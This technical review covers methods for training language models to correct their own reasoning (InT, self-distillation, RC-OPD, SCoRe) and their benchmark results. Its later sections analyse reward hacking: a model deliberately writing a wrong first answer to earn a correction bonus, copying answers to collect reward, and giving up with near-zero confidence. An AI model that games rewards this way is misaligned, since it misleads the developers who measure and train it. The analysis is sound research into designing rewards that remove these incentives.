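A filter for the exact answer can miss an equivalent form of it. One sample problem is to find the smallest possible number of distinct blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms in an infinite sequence of integers that never settles into repetition. The answer is 2,026. The model's replacement step mentions a sequence of this kind with exactly k + 1 distinct blocks of length k. In its self-check, the model concludes that the step does not give the answer away because 2,026 does not appear in it. But setting k to 2,025 gives 2,026.

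Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, measured how often short hints based on reference solutions leak the answer. They told the models writing the hints not to include the final answer, and a text search found no copies of it. But a model-assisted audit of 1,200 problems found an equivalent of the answer in 1.42% of the hints that named a strategy. When the much smaller Qwen3-8B wrote the hints, the figure was 4.17%. These hints averaged about 39 tokens. InT's replacements are longer and aim to rescue a particular attempt, so they may leak the answer more often.

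*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) uses another safeguard. Its critic reads the reference solution but may quote only from the student's attempt, though it can still paraphrase the solution in its own comments.

### What the model should imitate

A repaired attempt has three parts: the sound steps, the replacement and the continuation. Yang and colleagues compared fine-tuning on different combinations of these parts, using 235 problems.

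| Fine-tuning text | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps and replacement, after the continuation test | 202 | 7.71% |
| Sound steps and replacement, without the test | 196 | 5.06% |
| Replacement alone | 162 | 2.87% |
| Sound steps, replacement and successful continuation | 111 | 2.31% |

If the model does not also learn the correct steps, it may start its answer differently and make different errors, so the replacement no longer fits. Yang and colleagues expected training on the continuation to narrow the range of endings the model explores. This training cut the number of solved problems almost in half.

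This training teaches the model, given only the problem, to write the better step where it used to make the mistake. The model never practises correcting a finished wrong answer. InT therefore trains better first attempts, and its benchmark results do not measure a fix rate or a break rate. Checking may improve too. On one competition problem outside the training set, the trained model noticed that its formula gave an odd result for n = 3 and changed the formula, while the untrained model did not. But this is one of only two examples, both selected by Yang and colleagues.

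### InT's benchmark results

One model in the main comparison receives the same reference solution and failed attempt as in InT, but writes a complete new solution for fine-tuning. All the trained models in the table finish with reinforcement learning. The table shows the success rate of single attempts for the first two tests, and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts for the last two.

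| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, Nov 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.68 | 41.61 | 26.24 | 20.79 | 25.08 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.46 | 46.46 | 35.21 | 22.72 | 31.96 |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 16.89 | 47.27 | 33.34 | 22.23 | 29.93 |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 11.56 | 27.45 | 25.19 | 20.51 | 21.18 |
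| Fine-tuning on whole rewrites | 15.53 | 38.65 | 36.72 | 23.93 | 28.71 |
| InT | 25.62 | 49.77 | 36.16 | 28.22 | 34.94 |

InT has the best average. Yang and colleagues report 33.72 for InT and 28.26 for reinforcement learning alone, a gap of 5.5 points, but those averages include the score on the training problems. On the four tests alone, the gap is 3.0 points.

Fine-tuning on the reference solutions made the model worse. Yang and colleagues link this to how improbable the text was under the original model. InT's training text was the most probable, followed by the whole rewrites and then the reference solutions. To imitate improbable text, the model has to change its predictions throughout, which made its later output more random and gave reinforcement learning a worse starting point.

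### A teacher that scores the student's text

*On-policy self-distillation* uses one model as both student and teacher, and does not need a written repair. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the original model that receives the reference solution but generates no text. A program feeds the student's answer to both models and records the probability each model assigns to every possible next token at each position.

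The loss is the average gap between the two sets of probabilities:

L = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ qₜ(v) log[qₜ(v) / pₜ(v)]

Here T is the number of tokens in the student's answer. At position t, the teacher gives token v the probability qₜ(v) and the student gives it pₜ(v). The inner sum is the same measure as in the KL penalty, but it now moves the student's probabilities towards those of the better-informed teacher.

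Suppose the student has written "192 divided by 7 leaves". It gives the next token "1" a probability of 0.70 and "3" a probability of 0.20. The teacher, which has read the solution, gives them 0.05 and 0.90. If we treat all other tokens as one, the inner sum is about 1.19. The sum is near zero where the two models agree. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, shows that the basic loss pushes each token's score up or down in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities. The update therefore makes "3" more likely and "1" less likely at this point.

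This loss doesn't use a verifier score, so the student can learn from a failed attempt even if every other attempt failed too. It also needs only one rollout per problem. Zhao and colleagues limited that rollout to 1,024 tokens, while their GRPO runs used eight rollouts per problem of up to 16,000 tokens each.

Self-distillation raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on three competition tests from 37.1% to 42.5% after 100 steps, while GRPO reached 37.7% at its best checkpoints. On larger models, the result depends on the checkpoints compared. When both methods are measured at their best checkpoints, self-distillation leads by 63.6% to 62.7% at 4 billion parameters and by 64.8% to 64.0% at 8 billion. At step 100, it scored 61.4% and 63.4%, slightly below GRPO's best.

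### How much the reference adds to self-distillation

Much of this gain may not come from the reference solution. Qwen3 models can either think at length before answering or answer directly. Zhao and colleagues had the student answer directly while the teacher scored in thinking mode, so the two would differ even without a reference.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, separated the two effects. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with different material in the teacher's prompt and tested it on 384 problems. After 100 steps, accuracy had risen by:

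- 1.80 points with no reference
- 1.67 points with the answer to a different problem
- 2.38 points with a complete reasoning trace
- 3.10 points with a polished solution

Giving the teacher the polished solution added 1.3 points compared with giving it no reference, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for testing six versions of the reference. On another model, SmolLM3-3B, the complete trace added 2.0 points at step 50. When the students wrote long thinking answers during training, the gains turned into losses on both models.

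A cap in the loss may help explain why the reference adds so little. Zhao and colleagues found that stylistic words dominated the loss, so they capped the contribution of each possible next token. Zhang and colleagues use a cap of 0.05. In the example above, "3" would contribute 0.90 × log(0.90/0.20), or about 1.35, without the cap. While a term is above the cap, it counts as 0.05 however the student's probability changes, so it has no gradient. The cap therefore removes the push towards "3" as well as towards stylistic words. It stabilised training, but it weakens the large corrections for which a reference should be most useful.

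A fuller reference is not always better either. Tian and colleagues gave teachers the full solution, the answer alone or a short hint. The full solution worked best at 1.7 billion parameters, but a hint giving a general way to frame the problem beat it by 1.4 points at 4 billion, and a hint naming a suitable strategy beat it by 1.6 points at 8 billion.

Robert and Qader point to work in which a teacher model that is given the answer assigns low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", and the student learns to stop reconsidering its steps. They cite relative performance drops of up to 17% in models trained to think at length. This explanation is unsettled, because when Zhang and colleagues relaxed the training loss at such words, the student used them about as often as before.

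### RC-OPD: showing the teacher a diagnosis

A teacher that reads the whole solution may also favour a conclusion that the student cannot reach from its own working. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Repaired Reasoning*, found that models shown a solution often adopt its conclusions without deriving them. In October 2026 they proposed *root-cause-guided on-policy distillation* (RC-OPD), which shows the teacher a diagnosis of the student's own error where it can:

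1. The student writes an answer in numbered stages and gets it wrong.
2. An outside model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads the attempt and the reference solution and finds the earliest substantive error. It writes a corrected stage, an explanation of the error with the result that the stage should reach, and a short derivation leading from the problem to the corrected stage.
3. The student continues from the sound stages and the corrected stage. It sees neither the reference solution nor the explanation.
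4. If the final answer is right, the repair passes. If it is wrong, the outside model looks for an error in the new continuation, and the student tries again. The main version allows two rounds.
5. If the repair passes, the teacher and student score the text as it stood before each correction. For the wrong stage, the teacher reads the explanation and the target result. For the sound stages, it reads the short derivation, and these tokens count one tenth as much in the loss.
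6. If the rounds run out, the student gets ordinary self-distillation on its original attempt, with the reference solution in the teacher's prompt.

InT trains the model to write the replacement step. RC-OPD uses the corrected stage mainly to test the repair, and trains on the text the student wrote before the correction.

The continuation test works best when there is reasoning left to do. In the remainder problem, the error is in the last step, so the corrected stage should reach 3, the final answer. The diagnosis prompt, as Shen and colleagues summarise it, does not forbid this. The student would then pass the test by copying the 3 from the corrected stage.

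#### Results

Shen and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 on three competitions of 30 problems each, with four answers per problem. PW-OPSD, a variant of self-distillation that weights tokens by their position, was best or tied for best among the other methods at each size.

| Training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.00% | 60.28% | 61.67% |
| Self-distillation with the reference | 40.28% | 62.50% | 63.33% |
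| PW-OPSD | 42.22% | 64.72% | 65.28% |
| RC-OPD | 44.17% | 66.11% | 66.94% |

At each size, RC-OPD gets 13 or 14 more of the 360 answers right than ordinary self-distillation, and five to seven more than PW-OPSD. Shen and colleagues describe its scores as averages over three training runs, but all nine of its competition scores are multiples of 1/120, as they would be for single runs. Averages over three runs would rarely all come out that way, so the results may be less certain than the description suggests. RC-OPD also uses an outside model, which ordinary self-distillation does not need, and some of the gain may come from that model's ability.

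Removing parts of the method from the 1.7-billion-parameter version gave these averages:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RC-OPD | 44.17% |
| No training on the sound stages | 42.50% |
| No fallback to the reference solution | 41.39% |
| No continuation test | 40.56% |

Without the continuation test, RC-OPD performed only slightly better than ordinary self-distillation. A plausible diagnosis may therefore be of little use until the student has successfully continued from the repair.

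More rounds of repair corrected more attempts but did not always produce a better model. In a separate experiment on 100 failed attempts, 51% reached the right answer within one round, 85% within two and 95% within three. Models trained with limits of one, two and three rounds averaged 41.94%, 44.17% and 42.78%, respectively. Shen and colleagues suggest that some training on the full reference solution remains useful because it shows the student other routes to the answer. But the drop from two rounds to three is only five answers out of 360.

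Some of those rescues may also have been luck, since the experiment did not test how often the student succeeds when it continues from just before the error without a correction. Another experiment in the paper tested this with Qwen3-4B, on 100 questions that the untrained model had got wrong. Continuing from the sound part of a failed attempt, the untrained model reached the right answer 30.25% of the time, compared with 46.50% after ordinary self-distillation and 54.75% after RC-OPD. Training therefore made the models better at avoiding an error from the same starting point, but the experiment does not show whether they would notice the error once they had written it.

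RC-OPD's clearest effect was on reasoning that was already sound, where it changed the model's probabilities 44.7% less than ordinary self-distillation did. At the errors, the model's probabilities were only 4.1% closer to those of a teacher that had read the diagnosis.

### One step or a whole solution

In InT, a one-step repair did better than a whole rewrite, scoring 34.94 to 28.71 on the four tests. A short repair keeps most of the model's own text, so the model has less to relearn. It also makes a leaked answer easier to find, and the continuation test can check whether the model is able to finish the solution from there.

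However, the comparison is not entirely fair to rewriting. A whole rewrite includes everything after the corrected step, and the fine-tuning experiment showed that training on a successful continuation is harmful even when only one step is repaired. Some of rewriting's disadvantage may therefore come from imitating the steps after the correction.

The effect of a repair may depend on how much of the student's reasoning it changes, rather than on its length. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the teacher a complete solution that copies the student's correct steps and replaces only the wrong one, in the student's notation. Robert and Qader report that this beat the ordinary reference solution by 5.27 points and GRPO by 16.11. Putting the ordinary reference in the teacher's prompt changed its preferences at every token, including in correct steps, whereas the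 edited solution changed them only where the student had gone wrong.

Rewriting the whole solution is better than replacing one step when little of the original is worth keeping, since one new step cannot rescue a plan that was hopeless from the start. Even when a local repair is possible, finding the right place for it is difficult. The critic in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* may list up to five possible locations for the first error, because it is prompted to consider missing the true location worse than listing too many. InT found usable replacement steps for only about a quarter of its hard problems. A model can attempt a full rewrite for all of them, but each rewrite still needs to be checked for conclusions copied from the reference solution.

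*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) starts from the finding that a teacher tends to continue a student's wrong reasoning even when it can recognise the error. The teacher therefore writes a critique first, and the student rewrites its solution from the error onwards. The teacher scores the new version with the critique in its prompt, and the student trains on that version without the critique. The method outperformed ordinary distillation from a teacher across six mathematics benchmarks, with the largest gains on competition problems.

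Developers can also combine the two approaches by trying a local repair first and using the whole solution when no repair passes the continuation test. RC-OPD does this, and removing the fallback lowered its average by 2.8 points.

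## When the second attempt barely changes the first

Many models trained to correct themselves return their first attempt almost unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. Kumar and colleagues call this *behaviour collapse*. They found it in 2024 after fine-tuning a model on examples of correction, and again after reinforcement learning.

### Fine-tuning on examples of correction

Before developing SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues tried to teach Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct itself by imitation. They prompted it for two attempts at many MATH problems and built two kinds of training data:

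- *STaR-style* data keeps the cases in which the model turned a wrong first attempt into a right second one.
- *Paired* data joins a wrong attempt to a right attempt at the same problem, although the model never made that correction itself.

They also made a larger version of each dataset, adding pairs in which both attempts were right, to teach the model not to change right answers. They report changes as shares of all 500 test problems. The table converts these into fix rates and break rates.

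| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR-style | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR-style, with right-to-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Paired | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Paired, with right-to-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

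In the plain STaR-style data, the answer changes in every example, and the model trained on it spoiled even more right answers than before. Adding pairs in which both attempts are right solved that problem but halved the fix rate. When the same kind of pairs was added to the paired data, the model no longer fixed any wrong answers or spoiled any right ones.

That last model's second attempts were still 13.6 points more accurate than the untrained model's. A developer who compared only second attempts before and after training would conclude that self-correction had improved a lot, when the model had only stopped making its first answers worse.

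### Measuring how much the text changed

To see how heavily each model edited its answers, Kumar and colleagues computed an *edit-distance ratio*. This is the number of edits needed to turn the first attempt into the second, divided by the total length of both. Suppose the first attempt is "192 leaves 1", which has 12 characters, and each inserted, deleted or replaced character counts as one edit:

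- Changing it to "192 leaves 3" takes one edit, so the ratio is 1/(12 + 12) = 0.04.
- Changing it to "192 divided by 7 leaves 1" takes 13 edits, so the ratio is 13/(12 + 25) = 0.35.

The untrained Gemini model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer. The fine-tuned models mostly made small edits and often changed nothing. The STaR-style model behaved much the same on training and test problems, while the paired model's edits differed somewhat between the two.

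The ratio measures how much the text changes, not whether the error is fixed. In the example, the smaller edit gives the right remainder, while the larger one keeps the error. A low ratio is therefore good evidence of collapse only when the final answers have also stopped changing.

### Old errors and new errors

Fine-tuning has a second problem, *distribution shift*, where the errors in the training data differ from those the model makes later. A model might practise correcting division errors and then, after training, make most of its mistakes by misreading the question.

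Kumar and colleagues tested this during training by giving the paired model both a fixed set of first attempts from the original model and first attempts from its own current version. As training progressed, the model corrected the fixed attempts more often, even on problems outside the training data, but corrected its own attempts less often.

The code experiments show the same contrast. After paired fine-tuning, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs written by another model, up from 47.3%. SCoRe reached 60.6%, so the two methods were about equal at fixing another model's errors. But when the models reviewed their own programs on HumanEval, accuracy fell by 1.8 points between attempts after paired fine-tuning and rose by 12.2 points after SCoRe.

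Reinforcement learning can avoid this mismatch because the model practises on mistakes it has just made. This practice seems to matter. In an experiment added to the published version of the paper, Kumar and colleagues removed the current model's own first attempts from SCoRe's training. The gain from the first attempt to the second fell from 4.4 points to 0.2, or one problem out of 500.

### Collapse under reinforcement learning

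Practising on current mistakes does not prevent behaviour collapse, however. It still occurred in the run described earlier, where Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt. They tracked how often the second attempt's final answer differed from the first's. This frequency soon dropped under this standard training, while SCoRe's first stage kept it up.

The frequencies in their plot lie roughly between 20% and 40%, so the collapsed policy seems to have kept changing some answers. In this experiment, collapse means that the policy changes fewer answers and the benefit from those changes doesn't grow. The paired model that neither fixed nor broke any answers is a more extreme case.

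### Two policies that earn the same reward

Kumar and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fact that, in training, a model can earn as much reward by giving its best answer first and leaving it alone as by improving its answer on the second attempt.

A formula makes the comparison exact. Let a be the share of first attempts that are right, f the fix rate and b the break rate. The average reward for second attempts is then

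a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

A policy with a = 0.5, f = 0.2 and b = 0 earns 0.6, and so does a policy with a = 0.6 that never changes its first answer. Training the second attempt can produce either policy, because it also changes the first attempt.

Kumar and colleagues came close to showing both when they extended SCoRe to three attempts with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They first trained the later attempts while keeping the earlier ones near their starting point, then rewarded all three, adding the usual bonus for progress. The table gives accuracy on MATH.

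| Training so far | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 16.8% | 17.0% |
| Third attempt rewarded, earlier ones held in place | 16.6% | 18.4% | 23.2% |
| All attempts rewarded | 23.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |

The last two rows have similar final accuracy, at 23.2% and 24.0%, but the gain from the first attempt to the third shrank from 6.6 points to 1.0 because most of the improvement moved into the first attempt. The same thing happened on a second mathematics test, where the gain fell from 7.1 points to 2.2. A user would prefer the last model because its correct answers usually come on the first attempt, but a researcher studying correction would find that most of the correction had disappeared.

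### What the argument leaves out

The tie between the two policies only partly explains the collapse on Gemini 1.5 Flash. At the start of training, copying was much better than revising. The untrained model scored 41.4% on its second attempts and would have scored 52.6% by repeating its first ones. Doubling its fix rate would have added only 4.6 points. A model whose revisions do more harm than good can therefore quickly earn more reward by no longer revising.

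The two policies would also have scored differently later in training. The training accuracies in the plot reach about 60%, so about 40% of first attempts were still wrong. A policy with the same first attempts that also fixed a tenth of its errors would have scored about four points higher. Standard training didn't find that policy, probably because a model that seldom proposes a new answer gives the algorithm few successful corrections to reinforce. Kumar and colleagues describe this as poor exploration.

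They also compare the collapse to memorisation, in which a model learns the answers to its training problems and so has no need to correct them. An accuracy of about 60% is little evidence of memorisation. The copying policy also doesn't fail on new problems, though the argument can seem to imply that it does. Training on single attempts gave the best first answers on the held-out problems, but such a model lacks a way to improve on them.

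The results do not show that a separate first stage is essential, because in the experiments described earlier, accuracy still rose between attempts when training used the progress bonus without that stage. Training needs some way to discourage the model from copying its first answer, but the evidence doesn't single out one method.

### Repetition after "try again"

Models that were never trained on second attempts behave similarly. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on single answers to mathematics problems, then gave it up to five attempts at each problem, with a prompt to try again after every wrong answer. On about 70% of the problems it failed, it gave the same wrong answer all five times.

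This result is stranger than SCoRe's, because the model was asked to try again only after a wrong answer, so repeating that answer could never succeed. Liu and colleagues also compared published models before and after reinforcement learning with four algorithms. The share of distinct answers fell in every case they report, from 78.0% to 65.7% in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 38.0% to 15.4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

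Their explanation concerns *entropy*, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability over different answers. If a policy ignores the history and answers afresh, the chance that two answers match is

Σ q(y)² ≥ e^(−H)

where q(y) is the probability of answer y and H is the entropy. Reinforcement learning tends to lower H, which raises the minimum chance of a match. A policy that puts 93% of its probability on one wrong answer would give that answer five times running in 0.93⁵, or about 70%, of cases.

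A confident model could therefore repeat itself this often without copying anything. That differs from the collapse in SCoRe's experiments, where the model trained on second attempts but still did not learn to use them. Researchers could distinguish confidence from copying by asking for five answers with no history in the prompt. If the model repeated itself just as often, confidence alone would explain the repetition.

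### Reports from code and newer models

Some small models hardly revise their work even before reinforcement learning. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked at cases where a model's second program was still wrong. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the edit-distance ratio between the first and second programs was 0.05 or less in 93% of these cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

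Nearly identical attempts undermine SCoRe's first stage, because training the model to improve the second also changes the first, which that stage penalises. When Cho and colleagues ran this stage on Qwen, the penalty grew out of control and the reward fell to zero. They then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen on its own first programs paired with second programs from Gemini, so that its two attempts differed. That copy trained stably, even with a strong penalty. SCoRe's first stage seems to need a model that already makes real revisions.

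*MM-ReCoder*, a 2026 paper on turning images of charts into code, compares two training schemes. One uses half its samples for single outputs without correction. The resulting model repeated its first output in 63% of cases and improved by an average of only 0.05%. The other scheme trains on second outputs that follow a shared first output. It produced strong self-correction but slightly lowered some overall scores. Sharing the first output may help because the algorithm then compares only revisions of the same output, so a better first output cannot account for a higher reward.

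The results in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) fit the pattern less clearly. Batjargal and Tomuro showed Qwen2.5-Coder-3B its failing programs with the error messages and fine-tuned it to write programs that pass. This resembles training on the paired data, but with recent errors. The model repaired 4 of 34 failing programs before training and 3 of 36 at the end, and its fix rate was below the starting level at every stage in between. They connect this to behaviour collapse, but they report no edit sizes, the counts are very small, and the model was also drifting away from its original way of writing code.

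A model may also fail to correct its answer because it cannot solve the problem. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes GRPO training on models that reasoned poorly in Korean. Given 100 of their failed solutions from each of GSM8K and MATH, the trained models did not learn to correct themselves in Korean. Changing their answers more readily would not have helped much, since they could not produce better ones.

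### Where the collapse did not appear

Training only the second attempt sometimes works. Cho and colleagues held the first attempts of three small models fixed and rewarded the second. On MBPP, the Python exercises used for training, scores rose from the first attempt to the second by 19.0 points for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and 2.2 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but fell by 0.2 for Llama-3.2-1B.

The 19-point gain on MBPP is partly due to weak first attempts, only 36.4% of which were right. With CoCoS, the paper's own method, the same model did better on both the first attempt (48.2%) and the second (60.4%, compared with 55.4%), though it gained only 12.2 points between them. On HumanEval, which was not in the training data, the 19-point gain shrank to 2.4 points. Still, the MBPP result shows that collapse depends on the model and the set-up as well as on the reward.

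The opposite failure, changing answers too readily, appears when someone argues with the model. In Abbasloo and Cheng's experiments, Qwen3-8B trained only on single attempts kept a right answer 28.1% of the time when Gemini 3.8 Flash argued for a wrong one. A version also trained on second attempts, with a penalty for abandoning right answers, kept its right answer 26.1% of the time. Both accepted about 98% of arguments for the right answer when their own was wrong.

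Single-attempt training left one model repeating wrong answers after "try again" and another abandoning right answers when presented with arguments against them. This difference may come from the prompts as well as the models, since an argument gives the model another answer to adopt and "try again" does not. A model that never changes its answer after "try again" may still change it far too easily when given an argument.

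### A failure to learn, or an exploited reward

Under answer matching, a model earns no reward for rewording a wrong answer, as in the reworded attempt at the remainder problem. Making only minor edits to wrong answers is therefore a failure to learn correction rather than reward hacking.

Copying right answers is rewarded, unlike copying wrong ones. If 60% of first attempts are right, a policy that copies every answer gets an average reward of 0.6 on its second attempts with a fix rate of zero. This exploits the reward if the developer meant to reward correction, but not if the developer meant to reward final accuracy.

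Training can remove this incentive by comparing only second attempts that follow the same first attempt, as CIPO does. If all eight second attempts in a group copy a correct first attempt, every advantage is zero, so training doesn't reinforce copying.

Partial credit lets a model earn reward for copying wrong answers as well as correct ones. CoCoS scores a program by the share of tests it passes, and its reward is half the first attempt's score plus the change in score between attempts. If a wrong program passes two of three tests, the model earns 0.33 for returning it unchanged and 0.67 for repairing it fully.

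Paying for any change causes the reverse problem. The 0.1 reward for a different wrong answer, described earlier, is one example. Liu and colleagues provide another in their remedy for repetition. They train the model over several tries and subtract

λ(1 − E/T)

where T is the number of tries, E is the number of distinct answers and λ sets the size of the penalty. Five identical answers cost 0.8λ and five different ones cost nothing. During training, the share of distinct answers rose from 80% to over 90%, and success within five tries was 88.5% on their main mathematics test, compared with 79.7% after single-attempt training.

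The model had stopped repeating its answers, but it could produce new ones without finding the error. On the remainder problem, a policy that guesses five different remainders from 0 to 6 includes the right one 71% of the time. The test also ends as soon as the verifier accepts an answer, so the model never has to decide when to stop.

A stricter test compares successive tries with the same number of independent answers, since only successive tries can use earlier mistakes. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes both kinds of test on GSM8K and finds little benefit from such training.

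## When it pays to get the first answer wrong

A model can also make its corrections look successful by starting with an error that is easy to fix. On the remainder problem, it could work out that the answer is 3, write 1 first, and then correct it to 3. Some rewards for improvement are higher for this than for being right both times.

If rollouts that go from wrong to right score higher than rollouts that are right throughout, the update makes the wrong first attempts more probable, whether or not the model plans it.

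### The payoff for failing first

SCoRe's second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement, whose size depends on α. Suppose an algorithm used the same rewards but, unlike SCoRe, credited the total to both attempts. Every token in the rollout would then share the credit for

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂

The four possible outcomes earn:

- Right, then right: 2
- Wrong, then right: 1 + α
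- Right, then wrong: 1 − α
- Wrong, then wrong: 0

A wrong first answer followed by a correct second one gets more reward than two correct answers when α exceeds 1. At SCoRe's setting of α = 10, the reward is 11 instead of 2.

If the repair succeeds with probability s, a wrong first answer gets an average reward of 11s. When s is above 2/11, or about 18%, this is more than the reward for a right answer that always stays right. The general threshold is 2/(1 + α), which is 33% for α = 5 and 67% for α = 2.

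Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, four are right throughout, two go from wrong to right, and two stay wrong. At α = 10, their average reward is 3.75. The two repaired rollouts are 7.25 above this average. The four that were right throughout are 1.75 below it, so the update makes them less probable.

The SCoRe-trained Gemini model fixed only 14.5% of its wrong first attempts, which is below the threshold. But those were real errors, often on problems the model found hard. It could probably fix errors far more often on problems it already knew how to solve. Under shared credit, the model's accuracies of 60.0% on first attempts and 64.4% on second attempts would earn an average reward of 1.68. A policy that got every first attempt wrong but matched the model's second-attempt accuracy would earn 7.08.

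The incentive can exist even before the model is good at repair. The untrained Gemini model spoiled 30.0% of its right answers and fixed 9.7% of its wrong ones. With shared credit and α = 10, its right first attempts would have earned an average of −1.3 and its wrong ones +1.1, because the penalty for spoiling a right answer is so large. These averages mix easy and hard problems, and SCoRe's first stage changes both rates before the bonus begins. Still, a large bonus could push first attempts toward wrong answers from the start.

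### Which attempt gets the credit

SCoRe avoids this incentive by crediting each attempt only with its own reward. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a *discount factor* of zero, where the discount factor γ is the share of the second attempt's reward that passes back to the first. For any γ, the first attempt's total credit is

r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)]

Failing first can therefore pay once γα exceeds 1.

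The run that passed 80% of the second attempt's reward back to the first used α = 1, so γα was only 0.8. The first attempt earned 1.8 if both answers were right, and 1.6 if it failed and the second attempt repaired it. Failing first would have earned more only with α above 1.25, so the run could not show whether a model would learn to fail on purpose. At SCoRe's usual α of 10, failing first earns more once more than a tenth of the reward is passed back.

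| Arrangement | First attempt's credit: right, then right | First attempt's credit: wrong, then right | Failing first pays if repairs succeed more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attempts share all the reward, α = 10 | 2 | 11 | 18% of the time |
| 80% passes back, α = 10 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 20% of the time |
| 80% passes back, α = 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | Never pays |
| Nothing passes back (SCoRe) | 1 | 0 | Never pays |
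| Failures replayed as new prompts (CIPO) | 1 | 0 | Never pays |

Replaying failures as separate prompts also works because the policy can't make a wrong answer worse in order to earn more for correcting it. In CIPO, a wrong rollout gets a reward of 0 when the policy writes it. When it later appears in a correction prompt, it is part of the input, and the update trains the policy only on the answers that follow. The first attempts that Kumar and colleagues sampled from the base model are also part of the input.

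A KL penalty on the first attempt gives much weaker protection if the attempts share credit. A policy that fails every time adds the least KL divergence by keeping the base model's wrong answers in their original proportions and dropping the right ones. If the base model is right with probability p, this adds −ln(1 − p) to the KL divergence. For p = 0.9 that is 2.3, so the penalty is 0.23 at the first-stage coefficient of 0.1, while a successful repair would gain 9. Cancelling that gain would take a coefficient of about 4, which would also make it hard for first attempts to improve.

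SCoRe's first stage is safe mainly because it gives no bonus for correcting a wrong answer. Even if the two attempts shared credit, a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn the same reward as two right answers, and the KL penalty would discourage any shift towards wrong first answers.

Abbasloo and Cheng describe the rewards in their re-run of SCoRe as "per turn, with no discounting across turns", which could mean that the first attempt received none of the second attempt's reward or all of it. If the reward was fully shared, α = 10 should have made first answers worse, yet first-answer accuracy rose on both models. On Gemma it reached 32.9%, compared with about 37% for the other training methods, but training kept first attempts near the base model for half of that short run.

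### Published rewards that favour a wrong start

Some published methods reward a repaired answer more than one that was right from the start. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) train a model to write an answer, a critique that ends in a verdict, and a revision if the verdict is negative. They wanted to make revision more useful because they had found that over 90% of revisions in existing reasoning models did not change whether the answer was correct.

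The first stage of reinforcement learning rewards a right first answer and a correct verdict on it, and leaves the revision out of the update. The second stage rewards a right final answer and adds a term for the revision. This term is highest when a wrong answer becomes right and zero when the model makes no revision. The second stage's update covers the whole output, including the first answer.

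When a successful repair earns a bonus on top of the reward for a right final answer, a right first answer that the model leaves alone earns less than a wrong one that it repairs. Suppose a right final answer is worth 1, a successful repair adds 0.5 and an unsuccessful one subtracts 0.1. Failing first then gives a higher expected reward if repairs succeed more than 69% of the time. These values are only illustrative, but any positive bonus for a successful repair creates the incentive.

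There is no direct sign that the model exploited the incentive to get the first answer wrong. On Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 43.92% after the first stage to 48.03% after the second. But the main results give only one accuracy per benchmark, so worse first answers followed by more repairs would not show up in them. Leaving the first answer out of the second stage's update would remove the incentive.

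*QA-LIGN* (2025) applies a similar idea to helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model writes a draft, reflects on it and revises it, and the GRPO reward signal includes a bonus for improvement. Because the scores are graded rather than pass/fail, a policy could increase its bonus by writing an only slightly worse draft. Whether training would encourage this depends on how much the draft's own quality is rewarded and whether the bonus is also used to train how the model writes drafts.

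### Giving each part its own credit

Separating the credit is the most direct remedy. A related experiment shows what can happen without it. Pavlenko and colleagues trained models to solve a problem and then state a probability q that the solution is right. In one version, they added the rewards for both parts and credited the total to the whole output, so a right solution earned 1 + ln q and a wrong one earned ln(1 − q).

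The model often learned to stop trying. In their example, it calls an equation unfamiliar, answers "Unable to determine" and gives a confidence of 0.001. This earns almost exactly 0. Suppose the model instead tries a problem that it solves with probability p, and honestly reports q = p. Its average reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is negative when p is below about 0.65. On those problems, giving up earns more reward unless the model can tell its right solutions from its wrong ones.

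When Pavlenko and colleagues credited each part only with its own reward, they saw no sign of this behaviour. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 76.7% on 500 MATH problems. The experiment did not include a second attempt to repair the first, but it shows that a model can sacrifice its solution for a reward attached to later text.

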